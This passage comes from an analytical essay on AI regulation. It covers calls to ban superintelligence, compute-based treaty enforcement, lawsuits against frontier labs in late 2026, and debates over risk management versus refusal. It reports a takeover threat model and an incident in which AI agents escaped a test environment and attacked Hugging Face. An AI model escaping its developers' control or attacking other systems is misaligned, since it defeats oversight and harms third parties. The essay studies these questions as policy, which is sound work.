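The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument explains why they want a prohibition instead of better safeguards. Engineers usually manage risk by testing, learning from accidents and correcting mistakes, but on this account nobody would survive a failure to control a superintelligent AI. Developers can test their methods of control only on systems too weak to defeat them, and must then trust those methods on the first system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

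The evolution analogy is open to challenge because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect their results and change their methods. They choose the training data, test a model thousands of times and retrain it when they dislike what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that tests show how a model behaves while people can still stop it, and that it may behave differently once they cannot. Neither point settles how much its behaviour would differ.

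In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of it only days later. This supports the step in the argument that capable systems push past obstacles in ways their makers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to eliminate people, or that it would succeed.

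One can also reject the certainty in the book's title and still accept the book's policy. Suppose a reader gives each of four claims a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true: superintelligent systems will have aims of their own, the aims will be wrong, nobody will correct them in time, and humanity will lose the resulting conflict. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and few people would board an aircraft with that risk of a crash. A sceptic who gives each claim 10% gets one chance in 10,000, at which point the medical or scientific benefits of superintelligence might outweigh the danger. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because people who split a prediction into many stages tend to set each probability too low. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to measure any of the four probabilities.

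### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a much shorter demand in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until two conditions hold:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
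- "strong public buy-in"

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025) counted more than 50,000 early signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

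The Statement's proposal is better described as a ban with conditions for lifting it than as a moratorium, the newsletter's term, because it sets no end date. The ban would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public also wanted it. The requirement for public support resembles the consent argument that other refusers make about policing and housing, applied to the whole population.

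Signing the Statement does not commit anyone to the book's argument. Its preamble also mentions economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security. Mowshowitz, who signed it, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he wanted the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though not zero, before anyone went ahead. This breadth helps explain the number of signatures, but it also leaves open what counts as a scientific consensus, whether a poll or a vote would show public support, and how to enforce the prohibition.

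### How governments could enforce a ban

A law against superintelligence needs a criterion that inspectors can check before anyone has built it. The usual candidate is training computation, the total number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion values, trained on 15 trillion fragments, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it imposes extra duties on the developer but does not make the model illegal.

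MIRI researchers went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train another general-purpose model on that scale.

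The next task is to find the chips. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, whereas 10,000 would need about three days, so an unregistered cluster is tolerable only if it is small. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter threshold in their book, where they say nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

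Governments could track new chips because production depends on so few companies. The most important are Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Governments could require these companies to record every sale and owners to move their chips into registered data centres. Inspectors would then count the chips and check what they were being used for. Chips already sold are harder to trace, though a large data centre is difficult to hide because of its power supply and cooling.

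A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less effective over time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only 1/64 as much after four years, so a training run within the limit could match the performance of one that would far exceed it today. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient training as well as training itself. Counting chips is a familiar kind of inspection, but enforcing limits on research would involve watching researchers and suppressing some of their papers.

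Any country outside the agreement could undo it. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the book also accepts force as a last resort. Supporters compare the agreement with nuclear arms control, where states accept inspection because they fear what their rivals would otherwise build. The comparison holds only if governments see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, because a government that expects to gain from it has a strong reason to cheat.

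Diplomacy has not gone nearly that far. In September 2026 several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on FLI's behalf but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

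### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to take action that governments had not. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems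 that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer, the California Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time could meet this requirement.

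EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders the plaintiffs want. The first would bar the five companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The second would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research towards more capable ones. The first order would be hard to apply, since a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at law. It would also bind only these five companies, so a Chinese laboratory could carry on.

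Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

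As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the complaint shows real problems with controlling AI but makes a much weaker case for this remedy. He points out that aircraft and medicines also behave in ways nobody can predict with certainty, and the law permits them because people can monitor and limit the risks. The plaintiffs would answer that superintelligent AI, unlike an aircraft, could kill everyone.

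Other plaintiffs are asking for less. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, which are also being sued for continuing AI development, of illegally agreeing to slow it.

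### The dispute with critics of corporate power

Public Citizen has campaigned against corporate power since the 1970s, and in this suit it also makes the argument about extinction. Other organisations have also found common ground. FLI, Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. In its summary, FLI warns against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". But the two camps have argued for years and still disagree about three things.

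Critics of AI development disagree about which harms deserve attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected present harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. People worried about extinction reply that extinction would kill the exploited workers too, and that a society can address more than one danger.

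Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe increased people's worry about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which remained the greater concern. The result counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. The study did not test whether warnings of catastrophe divert legislators' time or donors' money, which are limited in a way that worry may not be.

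The second disagreement is about who benefits from talk of extinction. The AI Now Institute regards the promise of human-level AI as a myth that shuts down debate, because objections to data centres or working conditions look trivial if such a technology is about to arrive. Warnings of doom can have the same effect, because they make a product sound immensely powerful and its makers indispensable. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that Public Citizen accused dozens of technology companies of hypocrisy for publishing an open letter about threats from AI after fighting regulation.

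Yudkowsky and Soares can easily deny that their warnings are advertising, since their policy would wipe out much of the companies' business. The motives of the executives, who warn of disaster and keep building, are harder to judge. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and some of the warnings are poor advertising. Companies list risks in stock market filings partly because investors can sue over what they leave out. Public Citizen's conduct suggests a way to reconcile the two views, since it condemns the companies for the warnings and also uses the warnings as evidence against them.

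How people explain the Hugging Face attack affects whom they blame. The nonprofits cite it as proof that companies cannot control their systems. Four days after they sued, California brought its own case under the same law. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames OpenAI for testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. California shares the worry of many corporate critics that talk of machines escaping excuses managers, though it is not refusing AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can be negligent for building something it could not predict, and California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable.

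The third disagreement, over enforcement, is the hardest to resolve. An effective ban would need an authority that could license chips, enter data centres and restrict research, perhaps worldwide. Critics of concentrated power have good reason to fear such an authority, which would probably answer to Washington and Beijing. A ban might also protect today's largest companies. If a court or treaty froze AI at its present level, OpenAI and Google would keep their best models and newcomers could never catch up.

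Supporters of a ban reply that building superintelligence would concentrate power further. If a company or government controlled a superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, the distribution of power among humans would no longer matter. They add that inspectors would monitor specialised chips and leave ordinary computers alone. This second reply was stronger when a dangerous model clearly needed thousands of chips. Each improvement in efficiency reduces the number needed, which brings more universities and small firms under inspection.

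The critics also have an enforcement problem. One of McQuillan's people's councils could reject a giant data centre in London but could not stop a company from building it in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Stopping construction everywhere would take an authority much like the one MIRI proposes. A critic who only wants to keep live facial recognition out of one city doesn't need such an authority, because a local ban protects that city's residents even if the next city buys the cameras. A local ban would not protect them from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

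## The objection that risk management assumes the system will be built

Opponents of live facial recognition and of superintelligence both complain that risk management starts too late. By the time anyone assesses a system's risks, somebody has usually decided to build it.

The fullest version of this objection comes from Kaminski (2023), a law professor at the University of Colorado who does not want to abolish risk management. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, she compared the EU's draft AI Act, the EU's data protection law, NIST's framework, a bill in the US Congress and a bill in Washington State. She concluded that risk regulation "typically assumes a technology will be adopted despite its harms".

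Refusers often argue that risk management has no way, as a matter of logic, to conclude that a system should not exist. Kaminski's word "typically" makes hers a weaker claim, that the people who manage risks rarely consider that conclusion in practice.

### The policy baggage of risk regulation

Lawmakers borrowed risk regulation from older fields such as environmental law and product safety. Kaminski argues that they also imported its "policy baggage", the habits and problems that risk regulation had developed in those fields.

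Kaminski describes the habit of repairing a technology instead of asking whether to use it as "techno-correctionist", a term from Eaglin's *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame* (2021). Eaglin's example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime and gives the judge a label of low, medium or high risk before sentencing. Legal scholars have argued at length about whether such software treats racial groups equally, and about how to present its scores so that judges follow them more consistently. Eaglin objects that scholars in both debates assume criminal justice has the kind of problem that numbers can solve, and that they leave out law's own role in filling American prisons, where 60% of inmates are Black or Brown.

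In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin (2023) rejects the idea that the law can only tinker with algorithms or help to abolish them. She criticizes scholars' choice of questions but does not conclude that courts must abandon the software. Someone could ask the wider question and still decide to keep the software.

Kaminski also argues that risk regulation neglects harms that are hard to quantify. A regulator can count car crashes, wrong doses of medicine and cases of identity theft, but has no obvious unit for a loss of dignity or autonomy. The draft AI Act required makers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", and the final Act kept almost the same wording. Kaminski asks how anyone could apply such a threshold to dignity.

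Opponents of strict regulation have noticed the same weakness. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by the free-market think tank AEI, argues that risk management presumes known consequences and measurable risks. It recalls the nineteenth-century rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. Regulators knew about runaway horses and guarded against a similar danger from cars, but the rule delayed the benefits of faster travel and gave the public a false sense of security. Difficulty in measuring risk is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse a technology. It weakens confident claims about both safety and danger.

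Experts can also make political choices while appearing to make technical ones. When American regulators set limits for cancer-causing chemicals in food, they used a factor of 100 to convert results from animals into a limit for people. The number looked scientific, but it came largely from the regulators' judgement about how much caution was appropriate. AI involves many such choices, because people disagree about what fairness means before anyone tries to measure it. The EU has left much of the detail of its AI rules to unelected private standards bodies.

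A more recent example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which companies use as technical guidance. NIST is revising it, according to a notice on the web version. In July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The government was deciding which harms the framework should cover, and it did not base that decision on a new measurement of them.

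The last two items of baggage concern what happens after a system has hurt someone. Risk regulation is usually designed to prevent harm and does not compensate people it fails to protect. Sometimes it even stops them from getting compensation in other ways. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case that Kaminski cites, a patient had sued over a catheter that burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims under state law. Regulators also learn from lawsuits what is going wrong. Without lawsuits, regulators updating their rules depend more on the companies they regulate, and those companies may gradually shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as capture.

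Only part of this baggage supports refusal. A legislature could set up a compensation fund or make a regulator more independent, and the same AI systems would still go on sale. The habit of repairing technology and the neglect of unmeasured harms matter more to refusers, because either could lead a regulator to approve a system it would have rejected after a wider inquiry.

Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit" for AI and doubts that abandoning it would be an improvement. She wants legislators to use more of its tools, including bans, licences that permit a system only under set conditions, mandatory off switches, and thresholds at which an operator must shut a system down. She also lists liability and design rules among the neglected options.

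### Four models under one name

Part of the dispute arises because "risk regulation" refers to several kinds of law. Kaminski distinguishes four, and some can lead more easily than others to a decision not to build a system.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, American agencies developed a quantitative model in which an agency estimates the harm from something, such as a chemical in drinking water, and weighs it against the economic benefits. This can lead to a ban if the harm is large enough, but the agency has to measure the harm first.

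In a second model, risk assessment serves as a form of democratic oversight. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before it goes ahead with a major project, such as a highway. The agency has to consider taking no action in the statement, so the procedure includes the question refusers want to ask, which is whether to build at all. However, the agency can report serious harms and build the highway anyway, and critics complain that the process requires only disclosure.

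The British model grew out of the Hampton Report of 2005, a government review of business inspections. Regulators decide which risks concern them, score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk, and send inspectors where the scores are highest. Under the report, regulators should also allow or even encourage economic progress and intervene only when there is a clear case for protection. Kaminski considers the EU's AI Act a clear descendant of this approach. The British scores help regulators divide inspectors among businesses that are already operating, but are little help in deciding whether a business should exist.

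The remaining model is enterprise risk management, in which a company looks for its own risks and reduces them as part of ordinary management. NIST's framework follows this model. The company repeats the process throughout a product's life, which a public hearing could not do, but it may keep the results to itself. It also decides whether to proceed, even though it may have spent heavily on the product and hope to profit from it.

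These differences explain why people can agree on an "impact assessment" and then quarrel about the result. Campaigners often have in mind the American environmental impact statement, which is published for public comment before work begins, while a company may produce a confidential file on how to make its product safer. Companies argue, plausibly, that publishing such files would discourage employees from writing down their worries. But if the files stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company considered stopping the project.

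### What residual risk leaves out

The logical form of the objection is easiest to examine with the arithmetic written out. In the simplest version of NIST's definition of risk, an analyst multiplies the probability of each harm, p, by its severity, s, and adds up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Safeguards reduce some of the probabilities or severities, and the residual risk is the value of R after those reductions. Suppose a manager compares several sets of safeguards and picks the one with the lowest residual risk. Every option compared is a version of the system in use, so this method cannot lead the manager to leave the system unbuilt.

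If a manager adds the option of not building, gives it a risk of zero, and compares options on risk alone, not building will always win, because a system that does not exist harms nobody. The same reasoning would rule out ambulances. The decision also has to account for the system's benefits, the cost of the safeguards, and the harms that would occur without the system. The manager should build only if the expected benefits, minus the residual risk and the costs, are better than the expected result of doing without the system or using the best alternative to it.

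Suppose the invented camera network described earlier scans one million faces a month and still makes one false match in 10,000, which produces 100 false alerts. If safeguards cut these to 10, the risk manager can truthfully report a 90% reduction, but there would be no false alerts without the system.

Whether 10 false alerts a month are acceptable depends on what the city gets in return. Suppose the cameras lead to 20 arrests a month of people wanted for violent crimes, but detectives would soon have caught 15 of them anyway. The cameras then contribute five arrests a month, which the city has to compare with the 10 false alerts and with whatever else it could have bought with the money. A manager who takes the cameras as given has no reason to find out how many of those people detectives would have caught without them.

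The example so far counts only mistakes, which leaves out the main fear of Selinger and Hartzog, who want to keep facial recognition from the police. Suppose the police also put protest organisers on the watch list, and the cameras correctly recognize them 40 times a month. Let *a* be the harm of one false alert and *b* the harm of tracking an organiser once. The expected monthly harm is:

- 100*a* + 40*b* without safeguards
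- 10*a* + 40*b* with safeguards
- 40*b* with software that never makes a false match

Accuracy removes the first term and does nothing about the second. It could even increase the second, because better software would miss fewer organisers.

A manager can include *b* in the formula, but it is hard to measure. A false alert leaves a record, such as a complaint or a wrongful stop, whereas an organiser who stays home from the next march leaves none. A manager who omits *b* for this reason has in effect set it to zero, which is Kaminski's point about numbers. Here that changes the decision, because better software might make the network acceptable if *b* is zero, but even the best available software will not if *b* is large.

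Some refusers would object even to a calculation with a generous value for *b*, because they think the police have no right to track peaceful protesters, whatever the total. A bright-line rule can express that view, but the formula can do so only if *b* is so large that no benefit could outweigh it, which amounts to the same rule.

### Where the toolkits begin

Many organisations manage AI risk with toolkits, which include checklists, software for finding bias, and templates for describing a model. A "model card", for instance, records what a model is for and how well it performs. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) reviewed these toolkits and found that most assume an organisation has already decided to develop the system. Even the toolkits for people outside the organisation help them examine a system that already exists. The improvements these toolkits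 suggest therefore tend to leave the underlying technology as it is.

Kawakami and colleagues write that teams often discover late that they lack suitable data, or that the tool does not fit the work its users do. By then they have invested in the idea and are more reluctant to consider another. If that is right, asking at the end of a project whether to build the system will produce fewer refusals than asking at the start, even with the same people and evidence.

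To fill the gap, they spent eight months developing a guidebook with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community groups. Its 132 questions cover a proposed tool's goals, its legal and social effects, its data, and the agency's ability to run it. Agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates are supposed to discuss them before deciding whether to go ahead. The participants considered these questions critical but said their agencies did not deliberately discuss them at that stage.

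The guidebook shows that a risk procedure can begin before the decision to build. It is weaker evidence about the results of using such a procedure, because the agencies were still planning trials when the paper appeared. The finding about other toolkits is also limited because it rests on the researchers' reading of the literature rather than a count.

A small survey offers some support for this objection. Chappidi and Singh questioned 28 practitioners, mainly about abandoned projects, and most reported no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so the answers may not represent the industry. They also found that very few responsible AI tools present stopping as an acceptable choice.

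Some newer guidance starts earlier. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written for organisations without large technical teams, advises them to consult the public while they are still conceiving a project, so that they can rethink it before release. By contrast, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, says many recent papers report that leading firms require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment. A company can use such a threshold to reject a product, but only after its own developers or a supplier have built it.

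### Rules that can stop a system

Defenders of risk management can point to texts that allow for stopping, such as NIST's framework. It states that when a system's risks are unacceptable, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. The mapping stage is also supposed to inform an early decision on whether to design the system, and the framework tells organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI. On paper, NIST includes the option that the manager in the example left out.

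The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk. NIST explicitly leaves that to laws, industry norms and the organisation itself, so a company can comply with the text while tolerating almost any risk the law allows. The word "until" also makes the halt a pause for repairs. That suits someone who fears losing control of superintelligence and would drop the objection if engineers solved the problem, but not someone who objects to a system's purpose, because repairs would not address that objection. Companies do sometimes stop work for safety reasons, as OpenAI did for short periods in 2026.

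#### The EU's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because a company cannot choose its own tolerance for the practices the article bans. The 2021 draft that Kaminski studied banned four practices, the final Act of 2024 banned eight, and legislators added a ninth ban, on sexual images, in 2026. Her description of bans as rare in AI law was fair when she wrote it, but it now understates how much the EU has banned.

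Each of the original eight prohibitions has limits:

| Prohibited practice | What Article 5 leaves legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Techniques unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Practices unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Scores that do not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
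| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | Predictions that do not rest solely on profiling or personality traits; support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Collecting images of particular people |
| Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including for law enforcement |
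| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

The ban's exceptions for live identification rely on risk management. A member state must first pass a law permitting it. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The suspected crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These conditions are close to the strict warrant rule that a defender of facial recognition might offer Selinger and Hartzog. Such a rule protects people at a march better than no rule, but it also lets a city install the cameras.

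Article 5 also prohibits less than refusers usually want, because it applies to selling, supplying and using AI systems but not to developing them. For live identification by police, it covers only use. The Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, or to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company can still develop live facial recognition and sell it to a police force on another continent. The objection therefore applies to Article 5, because it allows somebody to build the system and stops certain people from using it.

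Enforcement started six months after the first eight bans took effect, because the Act's provisions on fines did not apply until August 2025. National authorities are responsible for enforcing most of the bans. An older case shows how hard the ban on scraping may be to enforce. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of faces from the internet, €30.5 million under existing privacy law. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. A ban with a large fine can keep a company from selling openly in Europe without making it delete its database.

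The European Commission has to consider every year whether to propose amendments to the list, and the ninth prohibition shows that legislators are willing to add to it. They could also remove a prohibition, so even a bright-line rule depends on continued political support.

#### Licences for drugs and reactors

American law provides a stronger counterexample outside AI. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To get approval, the company has to show, normally through controlled trials, that the drug works and is safe enough for its purpose. Kaminski points out that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both start from a ban and lift it only when they consider a technology safe enough. She regards both approaches as forms of risk regulation.

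A licensing requirement keeps a product off the market while it is unclear whether its risks are acceptable. This is a version of the precautionary principle, the view that possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm will occur. Under NIST's framework, by contrast, work continues unless the organisation finds an unacceptable risk, and under Article 5, a practice is legal unless legislators have listed it.

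A controlled drug trial also includes the comparison missing from the camera example. Some patients receive the drug and others receive a placebo or the usual treatment, so researchers can see how many would have recovered without the drug. A city could test cameras in a similar way by using them in only some districts.

A company can invent a drug and make it for research before getting permission to sell it, though it needs clearance to test it on people. An electricity company generally needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts to build a reactor. Nuclear licensing is therefore the better answer to people who want a decision before construction, and the closer model for large AI training runs.

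Kaminski found no true licensing system in any of the AI laws and proposals she studied. The closest was the EU's "conformity assessment", which a maker must complete before selling a high-risk system. She calls it "ultra-lite" licensing. An outside body inspects some systems that could physically injure people, but makers check their own work for most systems that mainly affect people's rights.

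A licence would not satisfy every refuser either, because the result depends on what the applicant has to prove. A test of whether a product works would stop software that claims to detect criminals from their faces, but it would allow accurate facial recognition, the kind Selinger and Hartzog fear most. To stop that, a licensing law would have to make the applicant justify the system's purpose as well as its performance. Regulators can also leave out harms they cannot measure. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's complaint that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk.

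### The claim about practice is the stronger one

Risk management does not, in general, assume that the system will be built. The FDA manages risk and can keep a drug off the market permanently. EU legislators classified certain AI practices by risk and prohibited them. A manager can also add "do not build" to any list of options, as U.S. environmental impact statements have long been required to do. A narrower version of the objection holds, which is that low residual risk is never enough to justify building something. For example, a company can show that its safeguards cut false alerts by 90% without showing that the city needs the cameras.

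The claim that risk management in practice assumes the system will be built holds up, although the evidence is uneven. It fits the toolkits that Kawakami and colleagues reviewed and most of the laws that Kaminski compared. But her American examples were a voluntary framework and two bills that never became law, so they don't show how regulators behave. The claim fits the EU less well, because legislators there considered whether to allow certain practices at all and banned nine of them. For high-risk systems that are not banned, the EU's AI Act sets conditions for selling them but leaves the decision to build them to the maker.

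If the problem lies mainly in practice, institutions can address it without giving up risk management. Before committing money, they could ask whether to build the system at all, compare building it with going without, publish the answer, and give someone outside the project the power to refuse. That would meet Kaminski's objection and much of Eaglin's. People who reject a system because of its purpose would still want a ban, since that outsider could study the cameras carefully and decide that five extra arrests a month are worth tracking 40 protesters.

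## The case for managing risks instead of refusing

Legal scholars who defend risk management usually accept that governments should ban a few uses of AI, but they object to refusal as a general answer to dangerous technology. They argue that refusal fails to account for the people a system would have helped and depends on definitions that modern AI models do not fit. They also argue that it commits governments to a decision when they know least about a technology, and that it does nothing about the many harmful systems no legislature would ban.

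### Not building can harm people too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed his version of the argument from cases about medicines, power stations and drinking water. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) attacked a strong form of the principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objected that it "leads in no direction at all", whereas critics usually object that it is too strict. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so the principle forbids them all.

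When a precaution creates risks of its own, a regulator cannot tell from the precautionary principle which group to protect. Long trials of a new drug protect patients from side effects, but some people may die waiting for it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a strict limit on arsenic in tap water would force small water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells with even more arsenic.

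Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. He developed this view at book length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The argument applies easily to AI. Reporters can interview a man whom police arrested because software misidentified him, but they can't find out which patient would have lived if a hospital had bought better software.

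However, few refusers hold the principle Sunstein attacks. Selinger and Hartzog argue that police will probably abuse facial recognition, not just that they might. Sunstein accepts weaker forms of precaution, which hold that a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. He also grants that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though it averages out to only one death. Opponents of superintelligence could say they ask for nothing more. Under Sunstein's approach, they would still have to consider the diseases a superintelligence might cure.

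*Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on the book, finds merit in Sunstein's criticism but says that his own proposals leave problems with cost-benefit analysis unsolved. A hostile review in the Catholic magazine *America* argues that the many deaths from tobacco and alcohol are no reason to ignore the more than 60,000 Americans killed each year by industrial toxins. That is a good answer to anyone who would tolerate pollution because smoking is worse, but it doesn't address Sunstein's point that some rules against pollution also cause deaths.

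#### A worked example

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks debates about AI have a similar blind spot. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she objects that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people who do the job now. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she lists what to compare: performance, scale and access, how explainable decisions are, how easy failures are to detect, the prospects for improvement, and who is liable.

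One of her examples is software that reads medical scans. According to headlines, it does slightly worse than two highly trained radiologists working together, but most patients will never have two such radiologists read their scans. Suppose that 10,000 people have a chest scan and 100 of them have a tumour. The numbers below are invented.

| Who reads the scans | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms |
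|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 92 | 8 | 400 |
| Software | 88 | 12 | 700 |
| One overworked general doctor | 75 | 25 | 500 |

A hospital with two specialists has good reason to refuse the software, which would miss four more tumours than they do and raise 300 more false alarms. At a rural hospital that has only the general doctor, refusing the software would mean missing 13 more tumours, but would spare 200 healthy people a needless follow-up test. Somebody has to weigh the two, but most patients there would probably want the software. A regulator who looked only at the 12 tumours the software misses might ban it in both hospitals.

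Refusers can reply that the rural hospital has options besides the software and the tired doctor. It could send its scans to specialists elsewhere, or the government could train more specialists. Comparing the software with today's understaffed service makes the shortage look normal, and cheap software may then become the reason nobody ends it. This objection is fair where someone is willing to pay for the specialists, but it offers little help to a patient who needs an answer this month.

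#### Human bias as the alternative

Lobel makes the same comparison for discrimination. Critics often cite an Amazon recruiting program that learned from the company's past hiring to disfavour women. They less often mention, she writes, that Amazon tested the program for bias and never used it. On the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, Lemley reviews another of her books and describes managers who end up hiring people like themselves, "people who are named Jared and play lacrosse". He suspects that AI attracts more anger because its discrimination is easier to see. An employer can run a program on a thousand applications, change only the names, and count how many results differ, which is much harder to do with a manager.

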